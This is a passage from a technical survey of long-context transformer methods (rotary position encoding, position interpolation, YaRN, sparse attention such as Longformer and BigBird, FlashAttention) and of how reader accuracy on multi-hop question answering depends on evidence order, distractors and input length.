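The dot product of two arrows depends on the angle between them. The arrows for a query at position *m* and a key at position *n* have turned by *mθ_j* and *nθ_j*, so position affects the score only through the distance *m* − *n*. If both arrows have length 1 and pointed the same way before the rotation, they contribute cos((*m* − *n*)*θ_j*) to the score. For the fastest pair, where *θ_j* is 1, tokens at positions 10 and 7 contribute cos 3, or about −0.99, as do tokens at positions 1,010 and 1,007.

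The pairs turn at different speeds. In LLaMA 7B, the smallest of the language models Meta released in early 2023, each query has 128 numbers and therefore 64 pairs. The fastest pair completes a circle every 6.3 tokens and the slowest about every 54,000. The fast pairs distinguish neighboring words, and the slow ones indicate roughly how far apart two tokens are.

### Position interpolation

The rotation formula works for any position, but a model trained on short texts still fails on long ones. LLaMA was trained on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) ran it on longer inputs and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step. On a collection of books, perplexity rose from 7.2 at 2,048 tokens to more than 1,000 at 4,096, about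 as bad as an untrained model's.

Chen and colleagues found that a model trained on 2,048-token inputs can fail on a question at position 3,000 even when the evidence is at position 2,900. They attribute this to training, which constrains attention scores only for the distances that occur in it. When they fitted the score formula to random points within 2,048 tokens, the values stayed roughly between −1 and 1 in that range, but the fitted curve exceeded 8,000 beyond it. One such score is enough to take nearly all the weight in the softmax, so a token far outside the trained range can leave almost no weight for evidence 100 tokens away.

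Their remedy, position interpolation, squeezes the new positions into the old range. If *L* is the trained length and *L′* the new one, the network rotates the token at position *m* as if it stood at

$$m' = m \cdot \frac{L}{L'}$$

To extend the limit from 2,048 tokens to 8,192, the software divides every position by four, so positions 2,900 and 3,000 become 725 and 750. This interpolation keeps all tokens within 2,048 positions of each other, but neighboring tokens are now only a quarter of a position apart, and the model has to adapt to this spacing. Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far the interpolated attention scores can deviate, and it is about 600 times smaller than the bound for scores beyond the trained range.

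The table shows LLaMA 7B's perplexity on the books. "Direct" means ordinary further training on 8,192-token texts without changing the positions.

| Version | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 | 8,192 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.20 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Direct, 10,000 steps | 7.21 | 7.34 | 7.69 | – | – |
| Interpolated to 8,192, 1,000 steps | 7.13 | 6.96 | 6.95 | – | – |
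| Interpolated to 32,768, 1,000 steps | 7.23 | 7.04 | 6.91 | 6.80 | 6.77 |

Interpolation without training gave a perplexity of 16 at 8,192 tokens and 112 at 16,384. After 200 training steps, both were close to 7. Extending the 7B model to 8,192 tokens took 1,000 steps of 64 texts each, or about half a billion tokens.

Chen and colleagues also hid a five-digit number in repetitive filler and asked the model to recall it. They counted a distance as reachable if the model succeeded in at least 20% of attempts, which is a low bar. Direct training for 10,000 steps raised the reachable distance from 2,048 tokens to only 2,560, while the interpolated models reached their full new length after 200 steps. Finding one odd sentence in filler is also far easier than connecting two passages, so the test shows how far back the model can look but not whether it can answer a multi-hop question at that distance.

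Interpolation can reduce accuracy on short texts. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about single paragraphs, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.2% for the 8,192-token model and to 64.7% for the 32,768-token one. Chen and colleagues suggest that BoolQ requires close attention to word order, which interpolation blurs by squeezing positions closer together.

### YaRN

Interpolation slows all 64 pairs by the same factor, although only some of them need it. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) starts from the number of tokens that pair *j* needs for a full circle, *λ_j* = 2π/*θ_j*. A pair with a short wavelength has already gone through every angle many times in training, so longer texts add no new angles. Slowing it down only makes adjacent tokens harder to tell apart. In the fastest pair, interpolation for a fourfold extension reduces the angle between neighbors from 57 degrees to 14.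 A pair with a wavelength longer than the training texts never completed a circle, and on longer texts it would reach angles the model has never processed.

YaRN therefore treats each pair according to *r_j* = *L*/*λ_j*, the number of circles it completed within the trained length. With *s* = *L′*/*L* as the extension factor, the new speed is

$$\theta'_j = (1-\gamma_j)\frac{\theta_j}{s} + \gamma_j\theta_j, \qquad \gamma_j = \begin{cases} 0 & r_j < 1 \\ 1 & r_j > 32 \\ (r_j - 1)/31 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

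Peng and colleagues found that the thresholds 1 and 32 work for the Llama family. In LLaMA 7B, with its trained length of 2,048 tokens, 17 of the 64 pairs have wavelengths under 64 tokens and keep their speed. Another 23 have wavelengths over 2,048 tokens and slow down by the full factor *s*, while the 24 in between slow down partly. In a fourfold extension, a pair that completed 16.5 circles has a *γ* of 0.5 and turns at 62.5% of its old speed.

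The method also makes attention slightly sharper by dividing every score by a temperature *t* before the softmax, where

$$\sqrt{1/t} = 0.1\ln s + 1$$

Peng and colleagues fitted this formula to the values that gave the lowest perplexity at several extension factors. For a fourfold extension, it raises the scores by about 30%.

Extending LLaMA 7B from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens with YaRN took 400 steps and 128 GPU-hours. Peng and colleagues list 640 GPU-hours for Chen and colleagues' extension to 16,384 tokens. They also report that YaRN hurt performance on short texts, but less than plain interpolation did. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the original LLaMA 7B scored 35.7, the 32,768-token version with YaRN scored 30.0, and the one with interpolation scored 25.9. A version with YaRN's selective slowing but no temperature scored 32.7, so the temperature may not help on every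 task.

The extension factor can also change with the input. In dynamic scaling, the software sets *s* to the current text length divided by *L*, or to 1 if the text is shorter than *L*. Short inputs keep their original positions, so the extension does not affect them. Because every token's rotation changes as the text grows, the software has to store the keys before rotating them.

### Local windows and global tokens

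Even with longer position encodings, full attention takes much more computation as the input grows. At 4,096 tokens it computes 16.8 million scores per head and layer, 64 times as many as at 512. Longformer reduces this number with sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the others. Every token attends to a window of *w* tokens around it, 256 on each side in the released models. For a text of *n* tokens, the number of scores is then about *n* × *w* instead of *n*², so it doubles when the text doubles in length.

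Information can still travel beyond the window, because each layer passes it on another 256 tokens. After 12 layers, a token's representation can draw on text up to about 3,000 tokens away on either side, but only through many intermediate tokens. Longformer adds a more direct path by making some tokens global, which means they attend to the entire input and every token attends to them. For question answering, all the question tokens are global, and for WikiHop the candidate answers are too.

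In the Quality Cafe question, the sentences about the diner and about *Old School* are too far apart to attend to each other. But in one layer the question tokens can gather the film titles from the diner's passage, and in the next layer the *Old School* passage can get those titles from the question tokens. Global tokens have their own query, key and value projections, which start as copies of the ordinary ones and are then trained separately.

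Beltagy and colleagues compared Longformer with a RoBERTa baseline that processed the same text in segments of up to 512 tokens. They put the question in front of every segment and joined the resulting token vectors before the final prediction. The baseline therefore received all the evidence, but it had no attention between segments.

| Model, base size | WikiHop accuracy | TriviaQA F1 | HotpotQA joint F1 |
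|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, 512-token segments | 72.4 | 74.3 | 63.5 |
| Longformer, 4,096 tokens | 75.0 | 75.2 | 64.4 |

Beltagy and colleagues attribute the small gain on HotpotQA to its labels for supporting sentences. A model trained on those labels can easily find the relevant passages and then concentrate on local text. WikiHop doesn't mark the passages along the reasoning chain, so a model benefits more from reasoning over everything at once. This explanation is plausible, and it fits the fact that a selector like Quark, which scores sentences one paragraph at a time, does well on HotpotQA.

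The HotpotQA reader was also not a pure test of long input, because one Longformer chose the most relevant paragraphs and a second one answered from them. The selection helped even though all the evidence would have fit in the input. *ETC* (Ainslie, Ontañón and colleagues, 2020) reports that the large Longformer's answer F1 on development questions was 78.8 in a single stage and 81.0 in two.

### Which parts of Longformer matter

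Beltagy and colleagues removed parts of the model one at a time and measured accuracy on WikiHop. All but one version trained for five passes over the data.

| Version | WikiHop accuracy |
|---|---|
| Longformer, 4,096 tokens | 73.8 |
| Same, 15 passes over the data | 75.0 |
| Limited to 2,048 tokens | 73.1 |
| Limited to 512 tokens, with full attention | 71.7 |
| No further pre-training after copying the positions | 73.2 |
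| No separate projections for global tokens | 72.2 |
| No separate projections and no global tokens | 65.5 |

The 512-token row isolates the effect of input length, since the model and its training were otherwise the same. Longer inputs added 2.1 points, or a little over 100 of the 5,129 development questions. Longformer's 2.6-point lead over RoBERTa partly reflects longer training, because it reached 75.0 only after 15 passes through the training data and led by 1.4 points after five.

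Global attention matters more than input length. Without it, Longformer scored 65.5 on the full 4,096 tokens, compared with 71.7 with full attention over 512. A model that can only pass information between nearby tokens can do worse with all the evidence in its input than a model with full attention over part of the evidence.

### ETC and BigBird

ETC, which Ainslie and colleagues at Google developed at about the same time, puts its global tokens in a separate sequence. The long sequence holds the question and passages. The global one holds a copy of the question and a summary token for each paragraph and sentence, up to 256 tokens for HotpotQA. Tokens in the long sequence attend to those within a radius *r* and to all the global tokens. With *n_l* long tokens and *n_g* global ones, the cost is

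$$O\big(n_g(n_g + n_l) + n_l(n_g + 2r + 1)\big)$$

Like T5, ETC encodes the distance between two tokens instead of their absolute positions, so its position encoding doesn't depend on the input's length. The base model treats all distances of 12 or more alike. ETC also uses these distance labels to mark relationships. One label links a summary token to the words of its own sentence, and for WikiHop another links each candidate answer to every place its name appears. These links connect distant passages about the same thing, as multi-hop questions require. When Ainslie and colleagues removed this structure, WikiHop accuracy fell from 73.2 to 70.7, while HotpotQA answer F1 fell only from 75.1 to 74.8.

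A longer input limit helped ETC on Natural Questions, where the typical Wikipedia article is about 4,000 tokens long. With other settings unchanged, raising the limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens increased its F1 for finding the right paragraph from 64.5 to 69.2. A better-configured version improved from 72.5 to 74.0 when the limit doubled from 4,096 to 8,192.

In *Big Bird* (Zaheer, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020), each token attends to a window of *w* tokens, *g* global tokens and *r* tokens chosen at random, so total computation is O(*n*(*g* + *w* + *r*)). The random connections are an idea from graph theory. In a network with mostly local links, a few random ones make the path between any two points very short, so information should spread through the text in fewer layers. BigBird applies the pattern to blocks of 64 tokens instead of single tokens, because graphics processors are slow at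 scattered lookups.

The table gives the approximate number of attention scores per head and layer for the average HotpotQA evidence set and for a full 4,096-token input. It assumes a 20-token question and each base model's HotpotQA settings.

| Attention | 1,316 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.7 million | 16.8 million |
| Longformer (*w* = 512) | 0.7 million | 2.3 million |
| ETC (*n_g* = 256, *r* = 84) | 1.0 million | 2.9 million |
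| BigBird (*g* = 128, *w* = 192, *r* = 192) | 0.8 million | 2.6 million |

Sparse attention cuts the number of attention scores by a factor of six or seven at 4,096 tokens, but only by about two on a typical HotpotQA question. The reduction grows with input length, so it matters most on datasets with long documents, such as TriviaQA.

Zaheer and colleagues compared base-size models on the development questions. Their version of ETC uses a wider local window.

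| Model | HotpotQA answer F1 | HotpotQA supporting-fact F1 | HotpotQA joint F1 | WikiHop accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 73.5 | 83.4 | 63.5 | 72.4 |
| Longformer | 74.3 | 84.4 | 64.4 | 75.0 |
| BigBird | 75.7 | 86.8 | 67.7 | 75.9 |
| ETC | 75.5 | 87.1 | 67.8 | 75.9 |

ETC has no random connections and does as well as BigBird, so random connections add little when there are enough global tokens. They do help when there are no global tokens. On SQuAD, with 512-token inputs, window attention alone scored 76.4, random connections alone 83.0, the two together 85.1 and ordinary BERT 88.5. BigBird's lead over Longformer is hard to interpret because BigBird used 16 times as much computation in pre-training, as Beltagy and colleagues point out.

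Sparse attention also has a theoretical limit. Zaheer and colleagues consider the task of finding, for each vector in a sequence, the one furthest from it. Full attention can do this in one layer because it compares every pair. For a sequence of *n* vectors, a sparse model with roughly *n* connections would need close to *n* layers, if an unproved conjecture about the difficulty of such comparisons is true. Question answering rarely requires comparing every pair, so the result describes the worst case more than it predicts HotpotQA scores.

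A more practical weakness is that distant tokens exchange information only through the few global ones. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *ERNIE-SPARSE*, call this an information bottleneck and report that performance falls as the number of global tokens shrinks. They also note that shifting the text by one token changes which tokens can attend to each other. Their model adds a representative token to each block and lets these tokens attend to one another in every layer, much as TranSync's anchors do. On five long-sequence tasks, it averaged 57.8% accuracy, compared with 55.0% for BigBird, 54.4% for a transformer with full attention and 53.5% for Longformer.

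### Exact attention with less memory

Sparse attention saves memory by dropping some connections between tokens. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) showed in *FlashAttention* that most of the memory could be saved while keeping every connection. Standard software computes the full table of *n* × *n* scores, writes it to the graphics card's main memory, reads it back to apply the softmax, writes the weights, and reads those back to average the values. Much of the running time is spent on these transfers, because the card can calculate faster than it can move data.

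FlashAttention splits the queries, keys and values into blocks small enough for fast on-chip memory. On Nvidia's A100, this memory is about ten times as fast as the main memory but holds only 192 KB per processor. FlashAttention computes one tile of the score table at a time and discards it after use. Each softmax weight depends on all the scores in its row, so the method keeps a running total for each row.

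Suppose a token's scores are 2 and 1 in the first tile and 3 and 0 in the second. Their exponentials are 7.4, 2.7, 20.1 and 1.0. After the first tile, the software keeps only the total, 10.1, and the average of the values so far. After the second, it adds 21.1 to the total and rescales the average to match. The final weight for the score of 2 is 7.4/31.2, or 0.24, the same as if the software had held all four scores at once. In training, it recomputes the tiles when needed instead of storing them.

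The number of attention scores FlashAttention computes still grows quadratically with input length, but the extra memory it needs grows only linearly. In a test on a GPT-2 model with 1,024 tokens, it performed 75.2 billion operations, against 66.6 billion for the standard method, because it recomputes some values. But it moved 4.4 GB of data instead of 40.3 GB and took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7.

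With FlashAttention, Ding and colleagues could probably have trained BERT-Large on a 1,500-token text using their 11 GB card, because attention scores and weights took up almost half of the memory required.

FlashAttention also changed the case for sparse methods. Dao and colleagues found that many approximate methods reduce the arithmetic but don't run faster, because they don't account for the time spent moving data. Up to 512 tokens, FlashAttention was faster and used less memory than every alternative they tested. Beyond about 1,000 tokens, some approximate methods became faster, but a block-sparse version of FlashAttention was faster still. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, credits the FlashAttention family of algorithms with making exact attention about as fast as approximate attention.

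Sparse patterns are also awkward to program. Standard libraries had no function for computing Longformer's band of attention scores, and Beltagy and colleagues' simplest implementation was too slow for anything but testing, so they wrote custom GPU code. Models that use full attention can all share one well-optimized routine. Peng and colleagues left a rival extension method out of their comparison partly because it was incompatible with one such routine, FlashAttention 2.

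### Encoders with long inputs

By 2023 researchers were using the two developments together. Chen and colleagues extended LLaMA with interpolated rotary positions and trained it with FlashAttention, and Peng and colleagues did the same with its successor. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models from a Distributional Perspective* (2024) describes the most popular method at the time as pre-training with rotary positions on sequences of limited length, then stretching the positions. Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, call rotary positions a core component of modern transformers, including language, image and 3D models.

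Later encoders in the BERT tradition also accept longer inputs. ModernBERT reads up to 8,192 tokens with rotary positions, though some of its layers still attend only to nearby tokens, as in Longformer. NeoBERT and EuroBERT, both from 2025, also use rotary positions and accept 4,096 and 8,192 tokens respectively. All three can read the average HotpotQA or MuSiQue evidence set in full. At 8,192 tokens, the table of attention scores for a single head would have 67 million entries, and standard software would have to store one such table for every head in a layer.

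### Recurrent memory

Another family of models keeps the input short and carries a memory forward. Transformer-XL, from 2019, reads a text in segments, and each layer attends to the previous segment's vectors as well as the current one's. The top layer of a 12-layer model therefore draws on the current segment and the 11 before it. The Compressive Transformer also keeps older segments in a condensed form. The Recurrent Memory Transformer, from 2022, passes a small set of memory vectors from each segment to the next. The computation grows linearly with the length of the text, which in principle can be unlimited.

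According to Chen and colleagues, the drawback is compression, because the model can consult only a lossy version of what it read earlier and may lose specific details. Multi-hop questions depend on such details. If a recurrent model reads the diner's passage first, its memory has to keep the film titles until the model reaches *Old School*. If *Old School* comes first, the memory has to keep the director's name before any passage has indicated that this film matters. Putting the question in front of every segment would help, but the question doesn't name the film.

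The early recurrent models provide little evidence on how much truncation hurts question answering. According to Beltagy and colleagues' review, researchers had tested Transformer-XL and the Compressive Transformer on predicting the next character, not on question answering. These models also read from left to right, so a later passage can't change the representation of an earlier one. Beltagy and colleagues consider them a poor fit for tasks that need context from both directions.

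### Raising the limit without training at that length

A model's software may accept inputs longer than any the model was trained on. The most obvious failure is in the positions, as with Longformer's random rows and LLaMA beyond 2,048 tokens. Stretching the positions raises the limit but doesn't remove it. Peng and colleagues extended the 7B version of Llama 2, Meta's successor to LLaMA, from 4,096 to 65,536 tokens. Its perplexity on long mathematical papers was 2.42 at that length but above 10 at 131,072 tokens. They then doubled the extension factor and trained for another 200 steps, still on texts of 65,536 tokens. Perplexity at 131,072 tokens fell to 2.37, so the positions had to be set for the full length even though the training texts were shorter.

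*Extending Context Window of Large Language Models from a Distributional Perspective* explains such failures by comparing the rotation angles in pre-training with those after an extension. Running past the trained length and compressing the positions both change how often each angle occurs, and the paper proposes a method that tries to minimize that change.

A model can also have valid positions and still read long inputs badly, because it has to learn to pick out a relevant passage among many. For example, when Khan and Kevin T raised the input limit of Laya, a classifier built on ModernBERT, from 512 to 2,048 tokens, accuracy rose by 6.2 points for the released version and by 21.6 points for the one they had trained on long documents.

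Training on the task itself can be enough for a model to learn to use the copied positions. The Longformer that skipped the 65,000 steps of further pre-training scored 73.2 on WikiHop, only 0.6 points below the full version, apparently because it had still trained on WikiHop's 43,738 training questions with inputs of up to 4,096 tokens. A developer without a large set of long training examples can't count on the same result.

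## Reader accuracy when all the evidence fits

The leading models of late 2026 accept about a million tokens, roughly 2,000 times BERT's limit. An evidence set from HotpotQA or MuSiQue takes up well under 1% of that, so truncation no longer explains wrong answers on these datasets. Readers still answer some questions wrong even when the evidence is in the input.

### Input limits in late 2026

OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which the input can take up at most 922,000. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists one million tokens for that model and 200,000 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. *Claude Fable Models by Anthropic*, from the catalogue LLM Reference, also lists one million for Fable 5.2, released in November. AI Toolbox (2026), a third-party guide, gives 1,048,576 for Gemini 4 Carbon, the same figure Google documents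 for its previous generation.

The table shows roughly how many average evidence sets would fit in each window, using the prompt lengths that Liao and colleagues measured.

| Model | Tokens | HotpotQA sets | MuSiQue sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (input only) | 922,000 | 620 | 365 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,000,000 | 670 | 395 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,048,576 | 705 | 415 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 200,000 | 135 | 79 |

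These counts assume the tokenizer of Liao and colleagues' Qwen reader. Anthropic estimates that a million tokens hold about 555,000 words with its current tokenizer, down from about 750,000 with the earlier one, so the same text now takes about a third more tokens. A million tokens would still hold nearly 300 MuSiQue sets.

The limit can also depend on the product used to access the model. Claude Opus 4.6 has a one-million-token window on Anthropic's developer platform, but Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 500,000 tokens for the same model in the chat product.

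A million-token context window is far too small for HotpotQA's full-wiki setting, which has five million paragraphs of about 145 tokens each, or some 700 million tokens. A retriever must first narrow them down. One can choose between giving the reader all the evidence and giving it a selection only after that search, or when someone supplies a fixed set of documents.

### Why a reader can miss text in its input

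Attention spreads a fixed total weight over all the tokens. Suppose one attention head gives a needed token a score of 5 and every other token a score of 0. In an input of *n* tokens, the softmax gives the needed token a weight of

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + n - 1}$$

That is 23% for 512 tokens, 5.6% for 2,523 and 0.15% for 100,000. To keep 23% at 100,000 tokens, the score would have to rise to about 10.3. Trained models can produce scores that high, which is how they find one odd sentence in a long text. But a distractor about a similar film or person may also score high, and then higher scores don't help.

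Models that read from left to right have a further difficulty with chains. If the passage on *Old School* comes before the one on the diner, the model processes it without the information that makes the film relevant. Tokens in the diner passage can attend to the earlier passage and make the connection, but the vectors already computed for *Old School* do not change.

The best-known measurement is from *Lost in the Middle* (2023), in which Nelson Liu, Kevin Lin and colleagues gave models real search questions with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. The rest were distractors that a retriever had ranked highly for the question. They then changed the position of the answer passage and kept everything else the same.

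With 20 passages (about 4,000 tokens), GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 76% of the questions correctly when the answer passage came first, 54% when it was tenth and 63% when it was last. It scored 56% with no passages, slightly better than when the answer passage was tenth. In a second test, the models had to look up a value in a long list of random keys, and some, including Claude 1.3, did so almost perfectly at every position. The effect of position therefore depended on the model and the task even in 2023. The models are now obsolete, and the study did not test multi-hop reading, because every question needed only one passage.

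*LooGLE v2* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of long documents from law, finance, games and programming, cites this finding as the reason for cutting the middle of any document that exceeds a model's window. Arjmandi objects that this does not follow, because a model may use the middle less reliably than the ends and still need what is there.

Anthropic's *Context windows* warns that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, an effect it calls "context rot", and advises developers to choose carefully what they put in the window.

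### Position, distractors and the number of hops

Liao and colleagues ran a small position test on HotpotQA. They trained a one-billion-parameter reader on 500 examples for each arrangement, using the same passages throughout.

| Position of the supporting passages | F1 |
|---|---|
| Original order | 0.379 |
| Shuffled | 0.396 |
| Middle | 0.401 |
| Last | 0.443 |
| First | 0.539 |

HotpotQA's original order is already random, so the gap between the first two rows gives a rough idea of the noise. Compared with that gap, putting the evidence at the front helped a lot and putting it at the end helped modestly. Putting it in the middle was no worse than random order, which differs from the 2023 pattern. The reader was very small and barely trained, and Liao and colleagues conclude only that position is not a complete explanation.

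The evidence on distractors is mixed. Arjmandi's comparison of two ways of shortening a text showed that weaker models improve on BABILong when only irrelevant prose is removed, but the gain was not steady. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.196 on the full texts, 0.200 when three quarters or half of each text remained, and 0.279 when one quarter remained.

On another benchmark, MRCR v2, removing distractors lowered one model's score. The benchmark consists of long conversations in which a user makes the same request several times, and the model has to reproduce one particular response. Arjmandi kept all of those requests and their responses, dropped other turns until about a quarter of the text remained, and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell by 0.112. Opus 4.7 lost 0.060 and Haiku gained 0.198, but neither change was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The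 cause of Sonnet's loss is unclear. Sonnet lost much more, 0.655, when the middle of the text was cut regardless of content.

The number of facts a question requires may matter more than either. Arjmandi used the three of BABILong's 20 question types that require one, two or three statements about people and objects. With 32,000 tokens of text, Opus 4.7 answered nearly all the one-fact questions and almost none of the three-fact ones. Removing three quarters of the filler raised its score by at most 0.20 for any combination of question type and text length, so a shorter text would not have fixed its failures on the three-fact questions.

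GPT-5.5 did far better, answering 221 of the 240 questions correctly across all types and lengths. Even if all 19 errors were on three-fact questions, it would have got 61 of those 80 right. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Arjmandi allowed GPT-5.5 up to 2,048 tokens of output, including its reasoning, and the Claude models only 256. Writing out the intermediate steps gives a model a way to connect the first fact to the second. Each combination of type and length also had only 20 questions.

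He et al. tested hops in computer code by giving models a whole repository and asking how many calls separate two functions. As the distance rose from two calls to four, accuracy fell from 31% to 23% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 30% to 20% for Qwen2.5-32B, while GLM-4-9B stayed at 22% or 23%. With 100 questions per distance, drops of that size could be chance. The number of calls is also the answer, so a model that tends to guess small numbers would produce the same pattern. This is weak evidence, although it agrees with the BABILong results.

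### Putting the supporting passages first

Liao and colleagues' main experiment changed only the order of the evidence. In one HotpotQA example, the reader had to name the lead character of the 1960s sitcom *Get Smart*. The input contained both passages it needed, on *Get Smart, Again!* and the actress Barbara Feldon, with distractors between them, and the reader answered "Agent 99", another character in the series. When the same passages came first, followed by the distractors, a second reader correctly answered "Maxwell Smart".

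One 14-billion-parameter reader was trained on evidence in its original order and another on evidence with the supporting passages first. Both were tested on the same 300 questions per dataset. The second reader's F1 was higher by 0.026 on HotpotQA, 0.039 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 0.070 on MuSiQue. A third reader got only the supporting text.

| Dataset | Original order | Support first | Support only |
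|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.780 | 0.806 | 0.796 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.782 | 0.822 | 0.844 |
| MuSiQue | 0.581 | 0.651 | 0.747 |

The cap of 3,072 tokens had cut some MuSiQue prompts, and moving the supporting text to the front protects it from the cut. To rule this out as the cause of the gain, Liao and colleagues repeated the comparison on questions whose supporting text was fully visible in both versions. The gain was still 0.075 on MuSiQue, and 0.025 and 0.027 on the other two datasets, so the order itself made the difference.

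The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. Retraining the readers with two other random seeds gave MuSiQue gains of 0.059 and 0.024, so the headline figure is the highest of three. On HotpotQA the three gains ranged from 0.011 to 0.026. But the gain was positive in all 19 combinations of reader and dataset tested, including those with much smaller readers.

Some of the effect probably comes from training, because a reader that always finds the answer near the front can learn to concentrate there. When Liao and colleagues gave the support-first readers evidence in the original order, F1 fell to 0.659 on HotpotQA and 0.296 on MuSiQue, well below the readers trained on that order. The MuSiQue reader trained on the original order did not benefit from support-first input (0.573 against 0.581). With the same change, a model with no task-specific training improved from 0.353 to 0.450,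 so training can't explain all of the effect.

The experiment also does not separate the effect of position from the effect of grouping, because moving the supporting passages to the front puts them next to each other and next to the question, which this template places before the evidence. The experiment relies on the datasets' labels to identify those passages, and no working system has such labels, so the gain is an estimate of what better ordering could achieve.

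The last column of the table shows that removing the distractors on MuSiQue added another 0.096 to F1, more than reordering did. The reader still lost a quarter of the available score when given only the needed passages, and neither a larger window nor a better ranker can recover that loss.

### When more text raises accuracy

LooGLE v2 seems to point the other way. Its 1,934 questions concern documents of 16,000 to two million tokens, averaging 256,000, and usually depend on details scattered through the text. A question may ask which earlier case a court cited at a blanked-out place, or whether a company's margins rose over several years. LooGLE v2 tested models with input limits from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, cutting the middle of each document to fit. Llama-3.1-8B's average score rose from 16.04 at 16,000 tokens to 24.16 at 128,000.

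They infer that the model used material from the middle, since a reader relying on the two ends would not have improved. That seems right, but the scores are low. Many of the questions have four options, and guessing on those would score about 25, close to the model's 24.

The effect is smaller within one model family. The version of GLM-4-9B with a one-million-token window averaged 28.63, and the 128,000-token version averaged 25.81. The longer version scored 45 rather than 23 on questions about players' behavior in games, but 19 rather than 28 on finding the law a court had cited. Models with longer windows did not always score higher across families either. GPT-4.1, with a million-token window, had the highest overall score at 59.2, but o3-mini, with a 200,000-token window, beat it by nine points at tracing function calls.

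On the finance questions, He and colleagues also found that models did better when they received only the values and formulas needed for the answer than when they received whole annual reports.

| Model | Window | Whole reports | Needed values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1 million | 70.8 | 93.3 |
| o3-mini | 200,000 | 57.0 | 96.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64,000 | 48.3 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,000 | 35.0 | 65.5 |

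The paper's text describes the opposite result, a drop when models get only the key values. But its main results list the same scores for whole reports as the table does, so the error is probably in the text.

For the models with short windows, the gap includes the effect of truncation. GPT-4.1 could read far more of the reports but still lost 22 points, nearly all of them on questions that combine several figures. It scored 90 instead of 100 when calculating one metric, but 48 instead of 87 when judging a trend.

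These findings are compatible with Liao and colleagues' because the experiments changed different things. In the support-first test, both readers had the same passages, and only the ease of using them differed. In the LooGLE v2 test, a longer input included evidence that a shorter one had left out. Suppose a 256,000-token document contains two needed details at random places. An input limit of 16,000 tokens keeps about 6% of the text, so it keeps both details in about 0.4% of cases, while a limit of 128,000 keeps both in 25%.

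Adding text to the input may supply a missing fact, but it always gives the model more to search through. The first effect is stronger when the input lacks most of the evidence, and the second is stronger once the input has all of it. Llama gained eight points while the share of documents with complete evidence grew much more, which suggests that both effects were at work. Arjmandi's experiments are consistent with this, since the same models lost a lot of accuracy when truncation removed evidence and mostly held steady when it did not.

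### Full evidence or selected passages

When all the evidence fits in the context window, a developer can send it as is, send a selection, or send all of it in a better order. Liao and colleagues tested these three options on 1,000 questions per dataset, using an off-the-shelf cross-encoder to rank the passages.

| Dataset | All, original order | All, ranked | Five best only | All, support first |
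|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.756 | 0.773 | 0.680 | 0.795 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.722 | 0.778 | 0.672 | 0.786 |
| MuSiQue | 0.535 | 0.536 | 0.424 | 0.593 |

Ranking the passages and keeping them all was never worse than the original order. On 2WikiMultihopQA, ranking gave most of the improvement possible with gold labels. On MuSiQue it gave almost none, presumably because the ranker rarely places every passage in a MuSiQue chain near the top. Keeping only the five top-ranked passages lowered scores by 0.05 to 0.11, so a mediocre ranker is better used to reorder passages than to remove them.

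With a ranker trained on the dataset's own support labels, five passages matched the full set in the earlier comparison on MuSiQue. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the two scored 0.794 and 0.793. But training such a ranker takes thousands of labeled questions from the same source, which a developer with a new collection of documents rarely has.

LooGLE v2 is a harder test of selection because its evidence is more scattered. He and colleagues split each document into 512-token chunks and gave two models the chunks most similar to the question. The last row is for the model's usual input, with the middle cut from documents over 128,000 tokens.

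| Chunks | Tokens | Llama-3.1-8B | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,048 | 12.26 | 10.80 |
| 16 | 8,192 | 16.64 | 18.85 |
| 64 | 32,768 | 24.47 | 22.80 |
| 128 | 65,536 | 24.69 | 21.80 |
| No selection | up to 128,000 | 26.25 | 26.17 |

Small selections of chunks did badly, and larger ones came close to the full input but didn't match it. For Llama, the difference between 64 chunks and the full input was about a dozen of the 645 questions. Searching in several rounds raised scores by one or two points with a budget of 32 chunks and lowered them slightly with 64.

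Selecting chunks worked better in a few cases. On questions that ask for a single financial metric, 64 chunks beat the full input for both models, by 9 and 15 points, but the percentages imply only 34 such questions, so the differences are three and five answers. On documents longer than 256,000 tokens, 64 or 128 chunks could beat the truncated document, because truncation had already removed much of the evidence.

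Accuracy on the legal questions depended heavily on the reader. Given all the evidence, Llama-3.1-8B picked the right law or case 19% of the time, and GPT-4.1 77%. BM25, which compares the text around the blank with each candidate, scored 42%, so a simple search can do better than a weak reader that has all the evidence.

#### Cost

For ordinary multi-hop questions, reading fewer passages saves little in absolute terms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those rates, reading the full MuSiQue evidence for 1,000 questions would cost about $20, and reading five passages per question would cost about $6. Writing 500 tokens of reasoning per question would add $20 in either case.

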